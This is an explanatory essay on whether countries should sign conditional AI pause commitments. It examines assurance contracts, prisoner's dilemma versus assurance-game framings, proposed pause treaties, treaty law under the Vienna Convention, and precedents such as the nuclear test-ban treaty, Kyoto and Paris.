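# Should countries sign conditional AI pause commitments that take effect once enough states join?

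## How a pledge that depends on others joining works

A conditional pause commitment is a state's promise to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, if a stated condition is met. The promise may take effect only once enough other states have made it, or only once AI has become too dangerous, and a treaty can combine the two conditions. A pause halts the development of more capable models, whereas pacing only slows it.

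People who propose such pledges worry mostly about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A disaster of that kind would spread beyond the country that built the system. Each country that holds back therefore protects all the others but bears most of the burden itself.

### Why a state that fears AI may still race

A government can take the danger of advanced AI seriously and still keep building it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, gives an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligent system, one that far outperforms people at nearly everything, and so a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose it also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds such a system and becomes militarily dominant, which it considers no better than loss of control.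 Holding back then carries a 20% risk of disaster and building carries 10%, so the United States builds.

AI companies reason similarly. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework to slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accept that no lab is in a position to slow down alone. Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, does not expect countries to give up a competitive advantage for long while others keep training.

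The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) illustrates this kind of problem in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* with a town that must build a six-foot dike before a flood. A resident who helps when nobody else does loses 100. If the others do build, the resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. The resident does better by staying home in both cases. If the others stay home, the resident lacks assurance that helping will achieve anything. The resident can also free-ride if the others build, enjoying the dike without working on it. Tabarrok points out that residents who would never knowingly free-ride could still drown if each expected the others to stay home.

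### The assurance contract

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough others sign too. David Schmidtz's *Public goods and the justification of political authority* (1988) discussed contracts of this general kind as a way for people to pay for shared goods voluntarily, and his 1991 book, *The Limits of Government*, developed the assurance contract. Klosko's (1992) review of the book called the contract its main innovation and "in essence a money-back guarantee". Tabarrok credits E. R. Brubaker with an early version in 1975. Schmidtz wanted to show that people could often do without a government forcing them to contribute. That makes the device a natural one to try on states, which have no government above them. But it also means that states, unlike Schmidtz's contributors, can't rely on a government's courts to deal with a defaulter.

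In an example with five equal states, each can choose to pause. A state that pauses loses 3, and each pause gives every state, including the one that pauses, a benefit of 1.

| Other states that pause | This state races | This state pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better by 2 in every row, because a state loses 3 by pausing and gains only 1 from its own pause. So all five states race and each gets 0, although each would get 2 if all paused.

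Now suppose the five states are offered a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Each state gets 2 if all five sign and 0 if any state refuses, so signing is never worse than refusing. No state can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the pause for everyone.

But "nobody signs" is also stable. If the other four states refuse, the fifth has no reason to sign, because its signature alone changes nothing. Of the 32 possible combinations of signatures and refusals, 27 are stable in the sense that no state gains by changing its own choice, and 26 of those produce no pause. Tabarrok adds that even a tiny drawback to signing makes matters worse. Each state that expects failure then has a reason to refuse, and its refusal makes the others' pessimism correct. For a government, the drawback might be a domestic fight over a treaty that never takes effect.

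Lowering the threshold to four signatures allows free riding again. The four signers get 1 each (four benefits less the cost of 3), and none of them wants to leave, because that would end the pause. The fifth state gets 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining, so every state would rather be the one that stays out. With three signatures, the signers break even while the two outsiders get 3 each, so in this example a threshold below four gives states no reason to sign.

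Requiring unanimity, however, gives every state a veto. Klosko objects that someone who refuses to sign gains enormous leverage over the rest. Schmidtz allowed for "honest holdouts", people who do not think the good is worth their contribution, but they are hard to tell from bluffers. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, another review of the book, explains that if the organisers may return with a second contract that leaves out whoever refused the first, a participant who wants the project can pretend not to. In the five-state case, the bluffer waits for a four-state contract and gets 4 instead of 2. A credible promise to make only one offer would remove this incentive, but diplomats can always call another conference.

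### Paying states to sign

Tabarrok's answer to the pessimism problem was the dominant assurance contract, under which an organiser pays the signers if the contract fails. Suppose the organiser promises each signer 0.5 if fewer than five states sign. A signer now gets 2 if all the others sign and 0.5 if they do not, while a state that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is strictly better whatever the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. The outcome in which nobody signs is no longer stable, because any state could gain 0.5 by signing.

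If everyone reasons this way, all five sign and the organiser never pays. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay every bank depositor in full, which prevents the run that would force the promise to be paid out. There is some evidence that the idea works with real people. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

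It is less clear who would be the organiser for a pause. In Tabarrok's model, the organiser is an entrepreneur who expects to profit if the contract succeeds. The bonus can be very small, but it has to outweigh the disadvantages of signing, which for a government are political and hard to offset with money. A bonus also doesn't prevent free-riding, because if four signatures are enough, a fifth state still does better by staying out.

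### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic so far assumes that states which sign also comply. Suppose all five have signed and the contract is active. A state that secretly goes on racing gets 4 instead of 2, and the four honest states drop from 2 to 1. Signing therefore leaves each state with the same incentive to race that the table shows. Tabarrok acknowledges that the model assumes an enforceable contract. States would have to rely on verification, meaning checks that others are keeping the agreement, and on whatever they can do to a state they catch cheating.

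*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change their speed of development at any moment. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a fixed time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

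The example also counts all states equally, though they are far from equal. *America First*, a 2026 essay, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and describes China as the only other one with a serious AI sector. Suppose pausing still costs each state 3, but a pause by either of two leading states brings every state a benefit of 2, while a pause by any of the other three brings every state 1/3. The total benefit to each state if all five pause is still 5. A contract signed only by the two leaders gives each signer a net benefit of 1, while a contract signed by four states but missing one leader gives each signer 0, so a contract's value depends on which states sign as well as how many.

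A sensible threshold would therefore name particular states or weight them, rather than just count them. A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement that depends on it or that it can undermine, and it matters in proportion to what it can build or help others build. For this reason, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence does not need every country. The team thinks a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could be enough.

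### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How much work a contract has to do depends on what states want most. In a prisoner's dilemma a state most wants to race while the others pause. In an assurance game, which many authors call a stag hunt or trust dilemma, it most wants everyone to pause, and races only because it does not trust the others to hold back. For two states the payoffs might look like this:

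| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2 | 5 |
| It races, the other pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses, the other races | 0 | 0 |

The assurance column uses the payoffs in Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), except for the 1 for both states racing, which is added here to fit their ranking of the outcomes. A state facing these payoffs should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is better than one in three. If a joint pause were worth 10 instead of 5, a chance better than one in eight would be enough. Katzke and Futerman claim on this basis that verification need not be perfect, since the worse a race looks compared with a joint pause, the less trust a state needs. In a prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust helps, because a state that is certain its rival will pause has even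 more reason to race.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is small enough that a state would race even when its rival has paused. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, gives a simple version of the argument. A state that races alone either wins or loses control of what it has built. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone has a positive expected value only when the chance of losing control is below 10%. Above that, a state whose rival has paused would rather pause too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar threshold by comparing the expected gain from outrunning a restrained rival with the shared cost of a rushed system. On either side of that threshold, though, a country in the paper's model that expects its rival to accelerate will want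 to accelerate too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also consider a danger so great that a state pauses whatever its rival does. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they express the loss from catastrophe on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about whether the technology is feasible, their formulas predict a race if that loss is below about 1.6 and an unconditional pause if it is above about 8.9. In the wide range between, each state pauses if the other does, so a conditional pledge fits best there. When one state is well ahead, the model can also produce a different bad outcome, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races to overtake it.

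In an assurance game, then, a contract that gets states to commit together solves most of the problem. Katzke and Futerman suggest a credible commitment by one state to cooperate if the other does, though they doubt that any realistic commitment could change what states want when survival is at stake. In a prisoner's dilemma, every state can sign the same contract and it can still fail the next day. The five-state example is a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the United States and China are in is disputed.

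### Two conditions that are easy to confuse

All of these contracts have a participation condition, a clause that delays a commitment until enough states, or certain named states, have joined. A danger condition instead delays a commitment until someone judges that AI has become too dangerous. The judge might be an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

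The word "conditional" does not show whether a treaty's pause starts when enough states join or when AI becomes dangerous. In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory backs and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sets out, the trigger is danger. *New AI safety treaty paper out* says the treaty would need the United States and China as parties to be effective, but their joining would not start the pause.

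If only two of the five states ratify a treaty with only a danger condition, a finding of danger obliges both to pause while the other three race, and each of the two ends up with −1. A participation condition of five would prevent this. But a treaty with only a participation condition starts its pause as soon as the last required state joins, even if some members think the danger is years away. A government that thinks so may refuse to sign for that reason.

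A treaty can require both ratification by enough states and a finding of danger before a pause begins. Once the required states have ratified it, the treaty enters into force, meaning that it becomes legally binding on them. Inspections and testing can then begin, while development continues until the testers report that AI has become too dangerous. If all the members believe that report, they will raise their estimate of the danger, and states that would have cheated on a pause a year earlier may now prefer to comply.

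## The case for signing and the treaties proposed

The best-known proposal for a conditional pause comes from Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. He argued in Time in November 2024 that many people find an immediate global pause unpalatable because human-level AI may still be a long way off and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. A promise to pause later, if AI comes too close to loss of control, might appeal to them as well as to people who already want to stop.

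### Why sign early

Supporters argue that governments give up little by signing. Under Barten's plan, people could go on using existing AI, and companies could go on building narrow systems for jobs such as climate modelling or finding new medicines. Companies could also build more capable general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk was low enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". A government that agrees with LeCun should expect the pause to be decades away, if it ever comes. It can therefore sign the same text as a more alarmed government that wants the safeguard, even though the two still disagree about the risk.

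No country would have to pause alone, also because Barten wants at least the United States and China to sign. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for a state only if it is confident that its rival is also constrained. Barten adds that once the most powerful countries have signed, each has its own reasons to check on the others and to stop anyone else from building uncontrollable AI.

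Signing early also puts the rules in place before a crisis. Barten thinks that one more breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could bring human-level AI within a few months of training. Diplomacy is slower than that. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before agreeing the START nuclear treaty, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that governments' will to act is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", for instance after a near miss, and a government in that position will want a text ready.

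I would be wrong, though, to call a signature free.

Barten's treaty would require governments to arrange audits of their leading AI developers from the start, whether or not anyone ever finds a danger. In the five-state example, a joint pause is worth 2 to each state. A government that sees only a 10% chance of needing the pause should therefore value the treaty at about 0.2, and will refuse to sign if the audits cost it more than that. Although sceptical governments have little to fear from the pause, modest upfront costs could still deter them because they expect to gain so little.

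### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Barten's treaty builds on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect once testers find that an AI system has an ability agreed in advance to be too dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in *Science* in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which Barten wrote with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin, sets out the procedure.

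The treaty Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose begins with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the rules apply. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and regulators can measure it. They give no figure and would let the AI safety institutes set and revise one. The thresholds in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference that leaves much room for disagreement.

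Once a model passes the threshold, public testers examine it at intervals during its development. They get more access than ordinary users and may be able to study the model's inner workings and retrain it. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and how it manages risk, and cloud companies report how much computation their customers use. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set limit.

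If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states must make sure its development stops. The risk could be loss of control, another malfunction, or malicious use. Ideally, the duty would cover military models too. Unlike several rival proposals, this one does not exempt an international laboratory from its limits.

Barten's article describes a broader halt, to "any potentially unsafe training" within a signatory's borders, whereas the paper proposes pausing only the model that the institutes have found too dangerous. Under the narrower rule, if the institutes stopped one company's model, its rivals could continue until the institutes had ruled on theirs.

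Barten gives a 0.002% chance of loss of control per year, or 1 in 50,000, as an example of an acceptable risk, and describes this as the limit we accept for nuclear reactors. The paper sets no limit of its own. A footnote cites a US regulatory goal for reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, which is five times as lenient.

Danger is the only trigger. Neither the article nor the paper specifies how many states must sign before the treaty takes effect, or what the first signatories would be obliged to do if the United States or China stayed out.

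In 2024 Barten wrote that all existing AI was far below the dangerous level. The Observatory did not repeat this claim in its March 2025 announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, and instead left the judgement to the institutes. The 2024 assessment is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. By September 2026, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development needed to slow down.

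### Proposals to stop without waiting for a finding of danger

In its current proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls on governments to stop the training of general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless developers can guarantee their safety. The limit covers any model that has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is likely to outperform GPT-4. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would approve large training runs and releases. PauseAI dated this version October 2024 and was still publishing it in May 2026. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the limit would block new frontier models as soon as it took effect.

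PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty. But it also says that individual countries, especially the United States, should pause now. These demands are compatible if a global pause soon replaces the national pauses. PauseAI does not specify whether the treaty could take effect before every country had signed. If it could not, any one of 193 governments could block it.

Scher and colleagues drafted a far more detailed agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The agreement would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

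Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because training keeps getting more efficient. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. For the same reason, their agreement, unlike Barten's treaty, would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

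The draft does not specify how many states must ratify it before it enters into force. It uses the date of entry into force only to set deadlines. For example, governments have 120 days from that date to move large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, and a review conference follows after three years. In practice the agreement could not work without the United States and China, because they are the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs it. The council acts by consensus, so either country can block a decision.

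MIRI has also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, which divides power differently. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority vote. Smaller countries might prefer this arrangement, but the United States and China would have to accept that the other members could outvote them.

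Under either version the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after years of successful research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and after governments have dealt with other risks such as misuse. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters as it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept these terms. They instead sketch a gradual route in which the two countries start with joint declarations, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits that other countries can join.

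### A one-month American pause

A note from the research group Forethought sketches a much smaller promise, though its author has stopped working on the idea. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI makes technology advance many times faster than before. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and many other issues.

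Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. This rewards states for joining, but it is not an assurance contract, because the American pause would go ahead whether or not others joined. The reward is limited, since the author expects the United States to keep the final say.

The author chose a month because the United States could probably pause for that long and keep its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. A one-month pause would use up about a sixth of that lead. The Forethought note concedes that the plan might fail if the lead were only a few months. It also suggests that the leading country could benefit from pausing, because rivals might then be less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it first.

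The main difficulty is timing, because the panel would have to act before AI posed a serious risk of takeover and before one country became powerful enough to ignore other countries' threats. But if it acted too soon, politicians would not yet see why a convention was urgent. One reader commented that the panel might declare an explosion merely because AI had met some benchmark. The same reader suspected that some governments would make larger concessions because they never expected to honour them, a concern that applies to any pledge that takes effect only when a specified danger arises.

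| Proposal | What triggers the pause | Who must join | What stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk | The US and China at least; no number set | The model found too dangerous, or all potentially unsafe training | AI safety institutes |
| PauseAI's proposal | Nothing further; it should start now | All UN members, but single countries should not wait | Training of general systems beyond GPT-4 | National governments, then an international agency |
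| Agreement by Scher and colleagues | Entry into force | The US and China, then others; no number set | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | The US and China jointly, with a technical body |
| Forethought's one-month pause | The start of an intelligence explosion | The US; others may join | Frontier development, for a month | A panel of experts |

None of the four includes an explicit participation condition, so governments that want one would have to add it. The simplest condition for Barten's treaty would be a clause bringing it into force once both the United States and China had ratified it.

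### Could the institutes judge the danger?

Barten admits it will remain difficult to determine how close to loss of control is too close. But someone has to decide, and Barten considers the AI safety institutes the best candidates because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private labs.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the evaluation of AI models as an immature science, in which nobody yet knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's results, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The paper quotes the UK's AI Safety Institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

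A worrying result can be hard to interpret too. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work the paper discusses, points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. It might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a bioweapon. Righetti recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to step in, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon. An equally convincing test for loss of control is harder to imagine, because a full demonstration would mean causing the disaster.

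Many verdicts will therefore fall between "safe" and "too dangerous", and it is unclear what the treaty would require in those cases. The paper says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it calls for a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. With tests this weak, few frontier models would pass if developers had to prove safety, and the treaty would come close to the immediate pause that Barten hoped to avoid. If the institutes had to prove danger, they might not stop anything until very late.

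A numerical limit would not solve this. Testers would need to see about 150,000 years of combined operation without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that a system's yearly chance of one is below 0.002%, and they might have to start over for a new model. Developers would instead have to base their safety case on an understanding of how the system works. According to the paper, safety cases might one day rest on mathematical models and formal proofs, but not soon.

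Another question is whose institute would decide that a model is too dangerous. Barten's article counts China among the countries with an AI safety institute, but the paper, published four months later, notes that China had no official national one, only five institutions that together performed similar functions. According to the paper, institutes would probably have to accept one another's results, because secrecy may prevent them from closely testing models built in other countries. The United States and China would then each rely on a body in the other country to report that a model built there was too dangerous. These bodies are public, so they are independent of companies, but they are not independent of the governments that want to win the race.

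MIRI's researchers conclude that it is better not to wait. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Scher and colleagues add that a late pause is harder to run because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, and by then there will be more chips to track.

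This objection is strong against a trigger set just before loss of control, but weaker against one set well before it. A treaty could require a pause when AI reaches an ability that testers can measure fairly well and that probably comes earlier, such as doing most of the work of AI research. It could also make a pause the default whenever the institutes cannot agree. Either change would make the trigger more reliable, but it would also bring the pause closer, so a government that signed because the pause seemed remote would have to reconsider.

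## Whether a conditional pledge would bind anyone or ever take effect

A government that signs a conditional pledge does not have to pause anything until enough others join. Sceptics think this makes the pledge nearly worthless. A government that never intends to pause can sign as readily as one that does, so other states learn little from a signature. The required states may never all join, and if they do, a member can usually leave. Meanwhile, each government that has signed can answer calls for action by pointing to its pledge and blaming those that have not.

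The sceptics are mostly right about the law. The record of past treaties is more mixed.

### What a signature requires

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, and China joined in 1997. For most major treaties, a government first signs the text and later ratifies it, often after a vote in its legislature. The government does not have to carry out the treaty until it enters into force.

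Article 18 creates a smaller duty in the meantime. A state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

It is hard to say what Article 18 would rule out for AI. Suppose the United States signs a treaty that will ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP once China ratifies it, and an American company starts a run of 10²⁵ FLOP a month later. This probably doesn't violate Article 18, because the signatories chose to let training continue until the treaty took effect. Building the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent would be a much clearer violation, but by then it might be too late for an objection to help.

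Negotiators can ask for more than this minimum. Article 25 lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. Signatories could start declaring their AI chips and admitting inspectors at once, and delay only the pause until every required state had joined. A state could still end its provisional duties by announcing that it would not become a party.

The Convention also covers treaties that don't say when they take effect, such as Barten's and the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under Article 24, such a treaty enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has consented. Any one of those states could therefore block it, which is probably not what the drafters want.

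### Leaving, and what happens when someone else leaves

Once a treaty is in force, its members must carry it out in good faith, but it imposes nothing on states outside it. Members can leave on whatever terms the treaty sets. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), the nuclear test-ban treaty would let a state withdraw on six months' notice if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

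Article 55 creates a problem particular to conditional pledges because it keeps a treaty in force even if membership falls below the number needed to start it, unless the treaty says otherwise. In the five-state example, requiring all five states to join would therefore prevent free-riding only until the fifth state ratified. One state could then withdraw and get a payoff of 4, while the other four would still have to pause and would get 1 each. To prevent this, the treaty would need a clause that suspends the pause whenever a required state leaves.

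If a state cheats instead of leaving, Article 60 lets any other member suspend the treaty for itself, provided the breach is serious and "radically changes the position of every party". Secretly training a more powerful system during a pause would very likely qualify. The member must first notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. Honest states therefore don't have to keep pausing while a cheat races ahead, as long as they can detect the cheating. But the Convention has no other penalty for cheating, and a state that wanted to race anyway may not mind if the others resume training.

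### A treaty that never took effect

The sceptics' best example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 and enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the list covered every member of the negotiating body, the Conference on Disarmament, that had nuclear power or research reactors. It included India, which had said during the negotiations that it would not sign.

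The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. By September 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, according to Bjertén's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (2025). But the treaty needs ratification by 44 specific states, and nine of them were still missing that year, according to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. So a treaty can also lose existing support while it waits to take effect.

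Yet states have largely behaved as if the ban applied. From the day it opened for signature to the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear test explosions. In 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council declared that a test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, the language of Article 18. Without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, its preparatory commission also built a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six North Korean tests. But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. A similar limit would be a greater handicap for AI, because the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted relies on inspectors.

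The treaty explains only part of this restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty existed. They had also learned most of what they needed from more than a thousand earlier explosions, so they gave up fairly little by stopping. An AI company that stops training new models gives up its next product, and its government may think the country is losing a military advantage. An AI pledge that isn't yet in force would have to overcome much stronger incentives to continue.

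### One veto for Russia, and a faster route

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, because the remaining industrialised countries accounted for only about 47%.

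Russia used this leverage to win concessions. Later in 2001, negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol entered into force in February 2005. Russia had little to lose by then, because the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions far below its limit.

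The European Union passed a law for its carbon market in 2003, before Russia had decided whether to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and launched the market a month before the protocol took effect. This counts against the idea that governments will always use an unfinished treaty as an excuse not to act. But a later amendment with a second round of emissions limits entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The protocol is still in force but now sets no limits.

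The Paris Agreement took effect much faster. Governments adopted it in December 2015, and it needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global emissions to enter into force. The United States and China, with about 38% between them, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force that November. It was also much easier to accept, because each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the agreement stayed in force for the other parties.

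| Treaty | What it needed to enter into force | Time from adoption | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | No nuclear explosions |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | 7 years | Fixed limits for industrialised countries |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 11 months | Targets that each country sets itself |

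Three treaties are too few to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the obligations. Still, they suggest that a treaty with light obligations can take effect quickly, and that a treaty with heavy obligations gives great power to any state that must join before it takes effect.

### Choosing the states that matter

A pause treaty could avoid vetoes by setting a threshold that friendly countries can meet on their own, but the pause might then leave out a leading AI power. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar objection to starting with democracies, arguing that if the risks are global, governance can't be limited to one coalition.

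A threshold based on computing power would also need care. If a treaty required states with 55% of the world's AI computing power to join, any state with more than 45% could block it by staying out. But a state with more than 55% could meet the threshold without its main rival. If the treaty also named the United States and China as required members, it would take effect only after both had joined.

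Naming two states gives each of them a veto, but that is still far better than naming 44. If each named state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratified would be about 90% with two states and only about 10% with 44. Real decisions are not independent, as Russia's shows, and 95% is far too high an estimate for the United States or China today. But each added name is another state that could block the treaty, so drafters should add one only if the pause couldn't work without it.

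Drafters could also set a deadline. If the required states had not all ratified within, say, two years, the signatures would lapse and the willing states could negotiate something else. Governments would then have less time to use an unfinished treaty as an excuse for inaction, although a holdout might wait for the deadline in the hope of better terms.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

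The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a further problem with danger conditions in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips to contribute, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, a "catastrophe" took €15 from each member. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

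In some groups, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who expected the others to contribute their shares was better off contributing too, because holding back would save at most €6 and bring on the €15 loss. Most of these groups avoided the catastrophe. The results changed little when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

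When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, and students contributed much less than their groups needed and less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the threshold had turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the student who contributed it. With the usual €0.05, the student got back €0.20 from a chip that was worth €2 to the group as a whole, but the expensive chips cost €1 each.

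With these payoffs, giving an expensive chip becomes worthwhile again if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges and found that behaviour differed sharply on either side of such a dividing line. A modest improvement in knowledge could therefore have a large effect if it narrowed the range past that line, but otherwise none.

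For AI, this suggests that governments can cooperate even if they disagree about how bad loss of control would be, as long as they roughly agree on when it would happen. They currently don't agree on when, so each government can tell itself that one more training run is unlikely to cause loss of control.

A treaty can replace the unknown danger point with a visible line, such as a compute threshold or a test result. States would then know when they must stop, but they would lack the incentive the students had when the threshold was known. The students held back because crossing it would cost them €15 each. A state that goes slightly past an agreed line may suffer nothing unless other states punish it or the line happens to match the real danger point. The students also played for small sums in groups of equals, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about how the US or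 Chinese government would behave.

### What AI companies promised in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began making conditional statements of their own. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, so even the weak duty in Article 18 does not bind the companies.

Anthropic's position changed a good deal over the year. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and there was no way to make them stop. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thought that stopping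 alone would not help anyone while competitors continued.

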